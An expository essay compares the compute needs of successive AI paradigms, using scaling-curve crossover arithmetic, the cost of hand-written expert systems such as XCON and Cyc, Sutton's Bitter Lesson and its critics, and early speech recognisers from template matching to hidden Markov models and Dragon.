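# Whether successful new AI paradigms used more or less compute than the methods they replaced

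## Terms and three ways to compare compute

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do tasks that otherwise take human thought, such as transcribing speech, translating or answering questions. Researchers have changed their leading methods several times since the 1950s, and each change also altered the amount of calculation required. Whether successful new methods required more or less calculation than the ones they replaced is partly a historical question, but it also matters because some forecasts of advanced AI assume that one can estimate how much calculation later methods will require from how much today's methods require.

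Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" is the best-known forecast of this kind. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model with 2020 algorithms, meaning a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then estimated when a project could afford that much computation. She based the first estimate on the human brain. To account for better algorithms, she assumed the requirement would shrink at a steady rate. She took that rate mainly from one study of image recognition, in which a 2019 network needed about 44 times less computation to train than a 2012 network with the same accuracy.

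In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander attributes most of the forecast's error to that rate. Cotra expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while the later estimate he cites is about 200%. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a more basic objection, that he expected a paradigm change which no steady rate could represent. Alexander concludes that no such change has come so far. Newer forecasts, including Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), still use "effective compute", which is the computation performed multiplied by a factor for better methods. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists how to measure progress in methods as one of two key uncertainties behind such dates.

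A paradigm here is a family of methods that share a way of making a machine competent. Early AI relied mostly on symbolic systems, in which people wrote down rules and facts, and a program applied them or searched through their consequences. Statistical learning replaced much of this hand-written knowledge with numbers that a program estimates from examples. It became the main approach to speech recognition during the 1980s and to machine translation over the next two decades. Deep learning, which trains networks of many layers of simple units, then displaced the older statistical models in one field after another from about 2010. These paradigms overlap. Neural networks are themselves statistical models and go back to the 1950s, and many systems mixed hand-written parts with learned ones.

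### What counts as compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a calculation takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is usually one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Compute differs from price, energy and time. The same 10^20 FLOP usually cost less on a newer generation of chips, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) mentions FlashAttention, a technique that saves time and energy in language models without changing the FLOP count.

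Training compute is the number of operations (FLOP) used to fit a model to data. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a survey of more than 120 learning systems, estimates it in two ways. When a publication describes the model in enough detail, the survey counts the additions and multiplications. Otherwise, it multiplies the training time by the speed of the hardware and by a guess at the share of that speed the program used, often 10%. A shortcut for neural networks, also used in Zhao and Ren's *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), is to count about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A network with a billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

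Running compute, also known as inference compute, is the compute a finished system uses each time it handles an input. The same network needs roughly two operations per parameter for every token, a multiplication and an addition, so after 60 billion tokens of use its running compute exceeds its training compute. Hand-written systems require no training, so their training compute is zero, and comparing training compute alone would make any learned successor look infinitely more demanding. Running compute is a fairer measure for these comparisons, though it leaves out the years of human work that went into the rules.

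Development compute is all the compute used on the way to the finished model, including trial runs, abandoned ideas and unreleased models. It can be much larger than the compute for the final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two Chinese companies, in twelve-month periods running into 2025, they estimated 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. These are shares of spending. The final run's share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does.

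The compute used to develop older systems is mostly unknown because researchers seldom reported it, which is why Epoch AI counted only final training runs. Comparisons between paradigms therefore have to leave most of it out, and it is hard to say whether this understates the total more for the established method or the new one. The established method has benefited from years of tuning by other people, while the new one may have gone through many failed attempts just before it worked.

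### Record, same performance and entry

A record comparison compares the compute used by the best systems of the new and old paradigms. A same-performance comparison measures how much compute each paradigm needs to reach a given result on a given task. Entry compute is the amount the new paradigm used when it first beat the old one.

A hypothetical example shows how much these comparisons can differ. Suppose the best speech recogniser of an old paradigm took 10^15 FLOP to train and gets 20 words in 100 wrong. A research group tries a new kind of model, trains it inefficiently with 10^16 FLOP, and gets 19 words wrong. The new paradigm's entry compute is therefore ten times what the old model used. Over the next few years, engineers learn to train the new kind of model with only 10^14 FLOP and still match the old result of 20 wrong words. Meanwhile, a large laboratory trains one with 10^18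 FLOP and gets only 8 words wrong. The new paradigm now uses a thousand times more compute than the old one on the record comparison, but ten times less on the same-performance comparison. The record comparison is useful for judging how large the field's biggest computers will have to be, and the same-performance comparison for judging how soon an existing ability will need little compute.

The record comparison mixes the effect of a method with the effect of its date. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable learning systems doubled about every 20 months before roughly 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Around 2015, a group of very large models appeared that used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as their contemporaries, and the compute used by models in this group doubled about every ten months. Over a decade, doubling every 20 months multiplies compute by 64, and doubling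 every six months multiplies it by about a million. So the best system of a later paradigm would normally use more compute than the best system of an earlier one, even if neither method inherently needed more than the other.

Comparing compute at a fixed level of performance avoids that problem, but it requires a test that stays the same over the years and a result that both methods can reach. If the old method stops improving before it reaches that result, no amount of compute will get it there, and the ratio is undefined. Entry compute reflects what a particular group of people did with a particular machine. They may have used more compute than they needed, or come to the idea twenty years after it would first have worked.

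### Scaling curves and the crossover

Whether a new method needs more or less compute than an old one can also depend on how good a result one asks for. The tool for seeing this is the scaling curve, which gives a method's error L as a function of the compute C that goes into it:

L(C) = E + a·C^(-b)

E is the error that no amount of compute can remove. In language modelling, for instance, no model can predict the next word with complete certainty. The rest, a·C^(-b), is the excess error. The number a sets its overall level, and b, the scaling exponent, determines how fast it falls as compute grows. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the excess error forms a straight line, which is steeper when b is larger. According to Zhao and Ren, halving the excess error takes 2^(1/b) times more compute. A small increase in b greatly reduces this factor, from about a million at b = 0.05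 to about a hundred thousand at b = 0.06.

Now take an old method with constants a and b and a new method with constants a' and b', where b' is larger than b. Let E be the same for both. This is a reasonable simplification if both learn from the same data, since Gundlach and colleagues treat E as a property of the data and found nearly the same value for each of the architectures they fitted. The old method with compute C and the new method with compute C_new reach the same error when

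a·C^(-b) = a'·C_new^(-b').

The two curves also cross at one point, where equal compute gives equal error. Call that amount of compute C*, the crossover. There

a·C*^(-b) = a'·C*^(-b').

Dividing the first equation by the second removes a and a' and leaves (C/C*)^(-b) = (C_new/C*)^(-b'), so that

C_new/C* = (C/C*)^(b/b').

The compute-equivalent gain f(C) is the factor by which the new method cuts the bill. In the definition of Gundlach and colleagues, the old method with compute C matches the new method with compute C/f(C), which makes f(C) equal to C/C_new. Putting in the last result gives

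f(C) = (C/C*)^(1 - b/b').

Below the crossover, f is less than 1 and the new method needs more compute than the old one. Above the crossover, f is greater than 1 and keeps growing.

With b = 0.05, b' = 0.06 and a crossover at 10^18 FLOP, the exponent 1 - b/b' is one sixth, and the formula gives these values:

| Compute of the old method (FLOP) | Compute the new method needs for the same error (FLOP) | Gain f(C) |
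|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 10^13 | 0.1 (ten times more) |
| 10^18 | 10^18 | 1 (the same) |
| 10^24 | 10^23 | 10 (ten times less) |

These numbers are illustrative and don't describe real methods. A factor of ten in compute can correspond to a modest gap in quality. If both methods use 10^24 FLOP, the new one's excess error is only about 13% lower. The gain is also sensitive to b'. If the crossover stays the same but b' is 0.055 instead of 0.06, the gain at 10^24 FLOP falls from 10 to about 3.5. If b' is 0.065, it rises to about 24.

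The gain also depends on the starting compute, so a gain quoted without its scale doesn't mean much. A new-method model that has used 10^24 FLOP matches an old-method model that has used about 1.6 × 10^25, a gain of 16, because the result being matched is now further up the curve.

All three comparisons can be read off the same pair of curves. Suppose the old paradigm's record used 10^12 FLOP when the new method arrives. The new method needs a little over 10^13 FLOP to beat it, so it enters using more compute. If the field had already pushed the old method to 10^24 FLOP, the new method could have beaten it with a little over 10^23 and entered using less. How much compute a paradigm seems to need on arrival therefore depends partly on how far people had scaled its predecessor. The record comparison can give a different answer. If laboratories in the second case follow up with a run of 10^26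 FLOP, the new record uses a hundred times the compute of the old one, even though the new method needs less compute to match any result the old method had reached above the crossover. The new method's steeper curve gives laboratories a reason to scale it up, since each further tenfold increase in compute removes a larger fraction of the excess error.

Real curves are less regular than this example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, presents the formula as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. The exponent also depends heavily on what one assumes about E. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving E out of a fit of error against model size changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports exponents from 0.048 to 0.074 for the same data, depending on the limits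 set for E. That range is wider than the gap between the exponents of the two invented methods above. Crossovers inferred from small experiments and gains extrapolated over many powers of ten therefore deserve some suspicion.

If b and b' are equal, the two lines are parallel and the gain is (a/a')^(1/b) at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calls this scale-invariant progress, in contrast to scale-dependent progress, where the gain is larger at some compute budgets than at others. Researchers disagree about which is typical. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues fitted models that let the exponents change over time and found the change negligible. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) describes theories in which the exponent depends only on the structure of the data, so changing the architecture could not affect it. But Gundlach and colleagues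 measured a steeper curve for Transformers, the networks behind current language models, than for the recurrent networks that preceded them.

The disagreement also affects the forecasts, because effective compute usually assumes a single multiplier at every scale. Epoch AI concedes in *GATE* that this misses differences between scales, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and calls the standard formula misspecified. If gains do depend on scale, a method could do worse than its predecessor in every experiment a small laboratory can afford and still outperform it at 10^24 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Such a method would be hard to recognise before someone had used that much compute.

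## Replacing hand-written knowledge with computation

The change from hand-written rules to learned models partly replaced human work with computation. The builders of expert systems, which are programs that make decisions in a narrow field, had to get the rules from specialists. According to an overview by the National Bureau of Standards (1982), a US government agency, researchers began to build these systems because earlier programs searched through possible solutions, and on many problems there were too many to search in a reasonable time. Expert knowledge of the subject often turned out to matter more than the search method. Getting that knowledge into a program became known as knowledge engineering.

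### How an expert system works

An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, a general program that decides which rule to apply next. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) gives MYCIN, which diagnosed infections and suggested treatments, as a well-known example. MYCIN's engine worked backwards from a possible cause of the infection. It looked for rules that could establish that cause, then for rules that could establish the conditions of those rules, and so on until it reached facts about the patient.

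R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) called XCON, mostly worked forwards. DEC sold its VAX-11 computers in so many combinations of parts that most orders were one of a kind. R1 took an order, added any missing parts and worked out where everything should go. John McDermott, who built it, describes the procedure in *R1* (1980). A working memory held the facts about the order so far. On each cycle the engine found every rule whose conditions matched those facts, picked one (preferring the more specialised rule if two overlapped) and carried out its action, which changed the facts. For example, one rule installed a power supply when a module was already in a cabinet, the cabinet had room for the power supply it needed, and a power supply was available. The run ended when no rule matched.

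These rules also saved computation. They almost always let R1 choose an acceptable next step, so it seldom had to try an arrangement and undo it, as human configurers often did. An average order took 1,056 rule applications and 2.48 minutes of processor time on a PDP-10, a mainframe of the period. At roughly two million instructions per second, that is about 300 million instructions, which one core of a current processor can run in well under a second. On two of 20 sample orders, R1 had to reject arrangements, and each rejected attempt required 281 more rule applications on average. McDermott thought the amount of computation would have been enormous if the rules had not narrowed the choices so much.

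### What the knowledge cost

In *The Formative Years*, his 1981 history of the project, McDermott puts the effort at "something less than a man-year". He spent several days at DEC learning the basics, studied two manuals, and in three person-months wrote a first version of about 250 rules that could handle simple orders. He then gave it harder orders and showed the results to DEC's specialists, who pointed out mistakes and explained what they would have done. Five months later R1 had about 750 rules. The special cases had added about 500, twice as many as the basic task had needed. Less than a man-year for 750 rules averages out to less than three hours of work per rule. Six specialists also had to check 50 test orders, which took them eight hours for the first, two for the second and about an hour for each of the rest.

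The hard part was getting specialists to say what they knew. McDermott pressed them for exceptions, and they usually assured him they had told him everything relevant. Then R1 would get an order wrong, and they would mention a condition that seemed obvious in hindsight. He suspected that people cannot easily recall the conditions for an action when given only the action. Edward Feigenbaum, whose group at Stanford built several early expert systems, gave the problem its usual name, the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. An expert system could improve only as fast as people could get knowledge out of specialists and write it down.

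The work continued after the system went into use. Stephen Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, calls maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from McDermott's university before they could maintain XCON themselves. DEC later set up a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship to train such staff, by which time XCON had 2,500 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is some 3,100 rules a year, four times as many as the whole system had in 1979. If changing a rule took as long as writing one had, these changes alone would have taken about four person-years every year.

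Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to try to do the same for common sense. His 1995 paper, *CYC*, reports that a person-century of work had produced about a million handwritten axioms, such as that you have to be awake to eat. At 2,000 working hours a year, this is about 12 minutes per axiom, including time spent designing the language and tools.

Lenat wanted programs to learn eventually, but he argued that learning happens at the edge of what one already knows. A program needs to know something about boxes and pens before it can tell which kind of pen "The box is in the pen" refers to. He therefore planned to write the first million axioms by hand and have the program start learning from text in the mid-1990s. The human work continued well past that date. Eighteen years after Lenat left the university, Stanford Magazine put the effort at 600 person-years and $60 million. MIT Technology Review's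 *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Cyc's staff still interviewing specialists for each new application. Lenat had also written that statistics could not settle questions like the one about the pen, but large language models, which are networks trained to predict text, now answer them routinely.

### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that general methods able to use a lot of computation prove far more effective in the end, and that the ultimate reason is the falling cost of computation. He summarizes the history in four observations.

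He notes that researchers often try to build their own knowledge into their programs. Most work as though the available computation were constant, in which case this would be one of the only ways to get better results. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available.

Sutton says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and R1 is a good example. DEC had tried several times to automate the job with ordinary programs and failed, but McDermott's rules worked within a year.

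His third observation is that the approach later stops improving and even hinders progress. Hand-built parts complicate a method and make it less able to benefit from more computation. Researchers also become attached to them, and working on knowledge takes time away from working on computation. XCON only partly fits this description. Soloway and colleagues called its performance satisfactory, but it became harder to change.

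In Sutton's account, a breakthrough finally comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. He thinks this happened in all of his examples, which are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he doesn't look for cases where it didn't. He also gives no operation counts, so it is unclear from the essay whether the winning methods needed more compute to match the old results or only used more to beat them.

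One way to make the argument precise is to use the scaling curves from the previous section. Built-in knowledge would lower a method's error when compute is scarce, but as compute grows, the error would fall more slowly or level off at a higher value. The knowledge is worth having until the curves cross, after which the general method does better. As computation gets cheaper, more projects can use enough of it to pass that point.

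### Expert hours against operations

That picture treats the knowledge as free, and the history of XCON shows that it wasn't. Suppose several methods reach the same result with different mixtures of expert hours H and operations N. If an hour costs w and an operation costs p, the cost of a method is

wH + pN.

Take one method that needs H1 hours and N1 operations, and another that needs fewer hours, H2, and more operations, N2. The second becomes cheaper once the price of an operation falls below

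p* = w(H1 - H2)/(N2 - N1),

which is the money saved on people divided by the number of extra operations.

Cyc's $60 million for 600 person-years comes to $100,000 a year, or about $50 an hour, which can serve as an example value of w. For the trend in p, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, used the actual costs of chess-playing systems and found a change of about 48% a year. They give 117% for Go. Since no price can fall by more than 100%, these figures only make sense as the yearly increase in the computation a dollar buys. At 48% a year, a dollar buys about 2,500 times as much after 20 years. The starting price of $1 per 10^12 operations and the three methods are invented, and the hourly wage stays the same.

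| Method | Expert hours | Operations | Cost at $1 per 10^12 operations | Cost 20 years later, at $0.0004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 10,000 | 10^12 | $500,001 | $500,000 |
| Some rules, some learning | 4,000 | 10^18 | $1,200,000 | $200,400 |
| Mostly learning | 1,000 | 10^20 | $100,050,000 | $90,000 |

At the first date, the hand-written system is the cheapest and the learned one is extremely expensive. The mixed system becomes the cheapest after about three years, and the learned one after about seventeen. After 20 years, the learned system costs less than a fifth as much as the hand-written one, even though it uses a hundred million times as many operations for the same result. A new paradigm can therefore be the sensible choice even when it needs far more compute to match the old one's performance. This is most likely when the old paradigm relied on people's time. When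 one learned method replaces another, there are usually fewer hours of work to save, so the difference in compute matters more.

Upkeep can make the mixed system cheaper sooner. Suppose that each year for five years, the hand-written and mixed systems both need half as many hours of work as they originally took, and no further training. The mixed system is then slightly cheaper from the start, at $1.70 million against $1.75 million. Frequent retraining would remove this advantage.

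The model leaves out an important requirement, that somebody has to know how to build the learned version. Lenat chose to write axioms by hand because he thought the existing learning methods would probably never scale up, not because computers were expensive. Cheaper operations can't move a field to a method that nobody has invented yet, although they make it cheaper to look for one. The model also treats the result as fixed, whereas Sutton is mainly interested in results that the older methods never reached.

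### How much progress came from computing power

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure computing power's contribution to performance directly. They collected records of both in five fields, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope of the line is the improvement in performance for each tenfold increase in computing power. The share of variation explained measures how closely the records follow the line.

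| Field | Measure of performance | Change with ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating of playing strength | +242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating of playing strength | +246 points | 49% |
| US weather forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Temperature error | 0.30 to 0.36°F less | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 87% |
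| Oil exploration at BP | Share of exploratory wells that succeed | +43 percentage points | 85% |

The protein figures come from only five systems because the researchers could extract computing figures for just those five from about 200 publications. The oil figures leave out the separate trend of oil becoming harder to find as companies use up the easy sites.

In each field, computing power grew by a constant factor with each equal step of improvement. This supports Sutton's emphasis on the price of computation. If operations stopped getting cheaper, each further step would cost about ten times as much as the last. Even as prices fell, spending in all five fields rose by orders of magnitude over long periods.

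The last column is not a reliable measure of the share of progress that computing power caused, though Thompson and colleagues come close to reading it that way. Methods were improving over the same years, and a line fitted to computing power alone also captures the effect of whatever improved alongside it. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have reached the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. In their conclusion, they include "the algorithm changes needed to harness it" in the contribution of computing power. They argue that the causal link is real because engineers test it. A weather service can run the same calculation for longer and see whether the forecast improves. They add that the owners of these systems would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that made no difference. Both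 arguments are good evidence that computing power helps, but they don't show how much of the progress it accounts for.

In at least one of the five fields, weather forecasting, computation has not displaced human knowledge. Forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into a grid of blocks and solve equations that physicists wrote. Halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions takes about eight times the computation. Between 1979 and 2016, the European forecasting centre reduced its grid spacing from 210 kilometres to 9. The hand-written equations make the extra computation useful. Sutton accepts that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks they tend to in practice.

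### Where the human work went

About a week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that machine learning still depended on human work. People designed a specific network for most learning problems, including the parts that let an image network recognise an object anywhere in the picture. They also assembled huge training sets, labelled them with what they wanted the system to learn, and had begun to design special chips around particular networks. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to count the effort saved on writing rules but ignore the effort spent on these tasks. He wanted to compare the total cost of each solution, including energy and the expense that was already putting large training runs out of reach of universities.

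This is a fair criticism of any comparison that counts only operations, and it means H never reaches zero in the cost model. But an hour of work on a network or a chip can serve many more tasks than an hour of work on XCON's rules, which were useful only for configuring DEC's computers, so the hours per result may still be far fewer. Neither Brooks nor Sutton tries to estimate them.

Brooks also objected that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, was slowing. Spending has made up for at least part of any slowdown. According to a February 2026 commentary on the economics site Econlib, private investment in AI in the United States could exceed $100 billion a year, and progress would have been slower without such sums. The recent growth in compute therefore came partly from higher spending, not only from falling prices, as a simple reading of Sutton would suggest.

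According to the same commentary, people once used their insight to encode intelligence and now use it to steer systems that learn. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a language model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Developers also pay specialists to write example answers and practice tasks. In 2025, one supplier, Labelbox, advertised a "massive network of subject-matter experts" to customers who train AI agents, though the advertisement doesn't show how many hours these experts work.

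Rating answers avoids part of the old bottleneck. McDermott's specialists were bad at listing exceptions but quick to notice R1's mistakes, and rating requires only the second skill. The training procedure uses many more operations to do what McDermott did by hand when he turned each complaint into new rules.

The largest human contribution to language models is the text they learn from. In the September 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton about the common view that these models are a triumph of the bitter lesson. Sutton agreed that they use massive computation, but said they also rely on putting in lots of human knowledge and may run out of text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models the next example of a knowledge-based method losing. He had discussed the same theme earlier that year in the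 Amii talk *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

People had already spent an enormous number of hours writing this text for other reasons, so a developer can get most of it for much less than it would cost to commission. Cyc's developers had to pay for the hours people spent entering its knowledge. A system that learned only from experience would have to replace the text with its own trial and error, which could take much more compute.

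Patel suggested starting with a language model and letting it learn from experience afterwards, which would use less compute. He pointed out that models trained this way had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning about the physical world. He accepted that starting from human knowledge could work in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice, and speculated that this was because researchers get locked into it. So far no system that learns from experience alone has overtaken language models as a general-purpose method.

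## Speech recognition from templates and rules to hidden Markov models

Speech recognition is one of the four fields in Sutton's essay, and it is unusual among early AI problems because researchers published how much computation rival systems used. In the early 1970s, programs recognised speech by comparing it with stored recordings or by applying hand-written rules about sounds, grammar and meaning. Hidden Markov models, which describe speech with probabilities, had largely replaced both methods by about 1990. They needed less computation to recognise a word than comparing it with a large set of stored recordings did. Whether they needed more or less than the rule-based programs depends on the systems compared.

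### Matching stored recordings

*Adaptation of Reference Patterns in Word-Based Speech Recognition* (McInnes, 1988) explains how a program can recognise recorded words. The program cuts each recording into frames, often 10 or 15 milliseconds apart, and describes each frame with a short list of numbers, such as the energy in different frequency bands. A template is the sequence of frames from a known word. The program compares a new word with every template and picks the closest.

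People don't say a word at the same speed every time, and they stretch some sounds more than others, so stretching a whole template evenly leaves many frames out of line. Dynamic time warping (DTW) finds the uneven stretching that makes the two recordings most alike. Let d(m, n) be the difference between frame m of the new word and frame n of the template. Let D(m, n) be the smallest total difference of any alignment that ends by pairing those two frames. In a simple version,

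D(m, n) = d(m, n) + min[D(m-1, n), D(m-1, n-1), D(m-1, n-2)].

The three terms in brackets stand for staying on the same template frame, moving to the next one and skipping one. The program fills in a grid with these totals, and the total in the last corner is the distance between the word and the template. There are far too many possible alignments to try one by one, so the program keeps only the best way of reaching each point on the grid.

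If both recordings have 100 frames, the grid has 100 × 100 = 10,000 points, each requiring a comparison of two frames. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words and one template per word, recognising a single word takes 10 million comparisons. If each frame consists of ten numbers, and comparing each pair of numbers takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition, the total is about 300 million operations. A system for many speakers needs several templates per word because people pronounce words differently. Twelve per word would raise the total to 3.6 billion.

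Real systems used shortcuts, such as skipping unlikely parts of the grid and abandoning badly matched templates early. Even so, Bisiani and Waibel describe computation and memory as an obstacle for vocabularies of more than a few hundred words. *A Digit Pipelined Dynamic Time Warp Processor* (Irwin, 1986) describes a chip designed just for this calculation and meant to handle up to 2,000 separately spoken words in real time.

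### How a hidden Markov model works

A hidden Markov model (HMM) replaces the stored recordings of a word with a small set of states, which correspond roughly to successive parts of the word. Each state has transition probabilities, which give the chance of staying in that state or moving to another at the next frame. If the chance of staying is 0.9, for example, the state lasts ten frames on average. Each state also has emission probabilities, which give the chance of each kind of frame while the word is in that state. Neural networks later took over this part. The states are "hidden" because the program observes only the frames and has to infer which state produced each one.

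To recognise a word, the program works out how probable each word's model makes the recording, and picks the word with the highest probability. The Viterbi algorithm does this by finding the most probable sequence of states. Let V(t, j) be the probability of the best sequence that ends in state j at frame t. Let a(i, j) be the probability of moving from state i to state j, and b(j, t) the probability that state j produces the frame observed at time t. Then

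V(t, j) = b(j, t) × max over i of [V(t-1, i) × a(i, j)].

Viterbi search is closely related to time warping. Taking negative logarithms turns its products into sums and its maximum into a minimum, which gives the same kind of formula as in time warping. McInnes shows that time warping is a special case of Viterbi search in which every template frame is a state and all permitted moves are equally probable. The two methods therefore differ mainly in what they search through.

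The amount of work is proportional to the number of frames times the number of permitted moves between states. This relies on the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the current one. The assumption isn't true of real speech. For example, McInnes notes that it gives unrealistic probabilities for how long a sound lasts. But without some restriction like this, the program would have to consider whole sequences of states, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the recording.

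The Baum-Welch algorithm can estimate the probabilities from recordings. It starts with a guess for each one. A forward pass through each recording calculates how well each state fits the frames up to that point, and a backward pass does the same for the frames still to come. Combining them gives the probability that the speaker was in a given state at a given frame. The algorithm then uses these probabilities as fractional counts. If, across the recordings of a word, the speaker is expected to spend 80 frames in a state and leave it 8 times, the new probability of leaving is 8/80 = 0.1. The algorithm then repeats the procedure with the new probabilities. Each round makes the training recordings at least as probable as before, but the result may not be the best possible.

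### Less work for each word, more in training

Levinson, Rabiner and Sondhi believed that their 1983 paper, *Speaker Independent Isolated Digit Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models*, was the first to compare templates and HMMs directly. They recorded 100 people saying the ten digits once for training and again several weeks later for testing. The template system reduced the 100 training recordings of each digit to 12 templates. The HMM system trained one five-state model for each digit and used vector quantisation, which replaces each frame with the most similar of 64 standard frames.

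The training recordings averaged about 40 frames, so a digit's 12 templates contained about 480 frames, while its HMM had five states. For each new frame of speech, the template system could make up to 4,800 comparisons across the ten digits. The HMM system made 64 comparisons to find the nearest standard frame and then updated 50 states. Shortcuts in real template systems narrow this gap, and Levinson and colleagues put the HMM's saving in time and memory at about a factor of ten.

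The HMM system was less accurate. It got 96.3% of the digits right against 98.5% for templates, or 37 errors in 1,000 instead of 15. Levinson and colleagues did not consider the difference large enough to recommend one over the other. Most of the loss seems to come from vector quantisation, because a template system that also used it got 96.5%. That system is the fairer match for accuracy, but it could also have saved some computation by looking up the differences between standard frames in a table, so the factor of ten includes some savings that templates could have shared. Two years later, in *Recent Developments in the Application of Hidden Markov Models*, Juang, Rabiner and colleagues (1985) replaced the standard frames with continuous probability distributions and got an error rate at least comparable to that of the best template systems.

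HMMs moved much of the computation from recognition to training. Levinson and colleagues describe template training as mostly data collection, with the heavy computation repeated for every word to be recognised. For an HMM, the heaviest computation is estimating the probabilities, which happens only once. This overstates the contrast a little, since choosing 12 templates from 100 recordings of one digit also takes computation. Comparing every pair of those recordings would take 4,950 alignments, about 40 times as many as recognising a word with the finished system.

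The more important difference is in how the two methods use additional recordings. With ten times as many, each round of HMM training takes about ten times as long, but the finished model still has five states and needs the same compute to run. A template system can benefit from the extra recordings by keeping more of them, which makes every recognition slower, or by averaging them, which loses information about how pronunciations vary. HMMs could therefore learn from a large collection of speech without becoming slower to use, but they also needed such a collection, and McInnes thought this might make them unsuitable for some applications.

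### Hearsay-I and Dragon

Recognising continuous speech is harder, because the program also has to work out where each word begins and ends. In 1971 a group of scientists proposed a five-year research programme on this problem, and the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded it. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* lists the programme's goals. A system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a restricted subject and grammar. It had to understand more than 90% of sentences, using about 300 million machine instructions per second of speech (300 MIPSS).

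MIPSS measures running compute. It allows rough comparisons between programs on similar machines, but it isn't an exact count of arithmetic operations, because it also includes instructions for moving data and branching.

Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University first demonstrated Hearsay-I in 1972. It had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, which proposed words and checked one another's proposals. In chess, for example, the meaning module used the board position to reject moves that made no sense. The system extended the most promising partial sentence first and went back to another if that one stopped fitting. Across several tasks, Hearsay-I got 69% of sentences wrong and used 3 to 15 MIPSS.

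James Baker, a student in the same group, demonstrated Dragon in 1974. He combined the grammar, the pronunciation of each word and the expected sounds into one network of states. Dragon used Viterbi search to find the best path through the whole network. It got 51% of sentences wrong and used 14 to 50 MIPSS.

Baker (1975), in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, compares the two systems on 102 sentences from one speaker, with the same machine and the same acoustic measurements. He also gives a formula for Dragon's running time:

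time = length of the utterance × (20.9 + 0.067 × number of states).

With 410 states, the running time was 20.9 + 27.5, or about 48 times the length of the utterance. With 2,356 states it was about 179 times, so a three-second sentence took almost nine minutes. The fixed 20.9 is mostly time spent analysing the sound, and the rest is the search. The next table gives running times as multiples of the length of the utterance.

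| Task | Vocabulary | States | Time from formula | Measured time | Words right, Hearsay-I | Words right, Dragon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 24 | 410 | 48 | 48 | 69% | 94% |
| News | 28 | 498 | 54 | 55 | 74% | 84% |
| Doctor | 66 | 702 | 68 | 67 | 49% | 88% |
| Desk calculator | 37 | 916 | 82 | 83 | 53% | 63% |
| Speech analysis | 194 | 2,356 | 179 | 174 | 33% | 84% |

Comparing these times with Reddy's range of 14 to 50 MIPSS implies that the machine, a PDP-10, ran about 0.29 million instructions per second. Dragon processed 100 frames per second of speech, so each state required about 190 instructions per frame. It did this work for every state, however unlikely, and took as long on clear speech as on unclear speech.

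Reddy describes Dragon as roughly 5 to 10 times slower than Hearsay-I. Baker's measurements suggest a somewhat smaller factor, about 3.5 to 7 depending on the task. Baker also says that he did not try to minimise the computation, and that his colleague Bruce Lowerre had already rewritten the program to run much faster with the same results. Dragon therefore used more compute when it was introduced than its method required.

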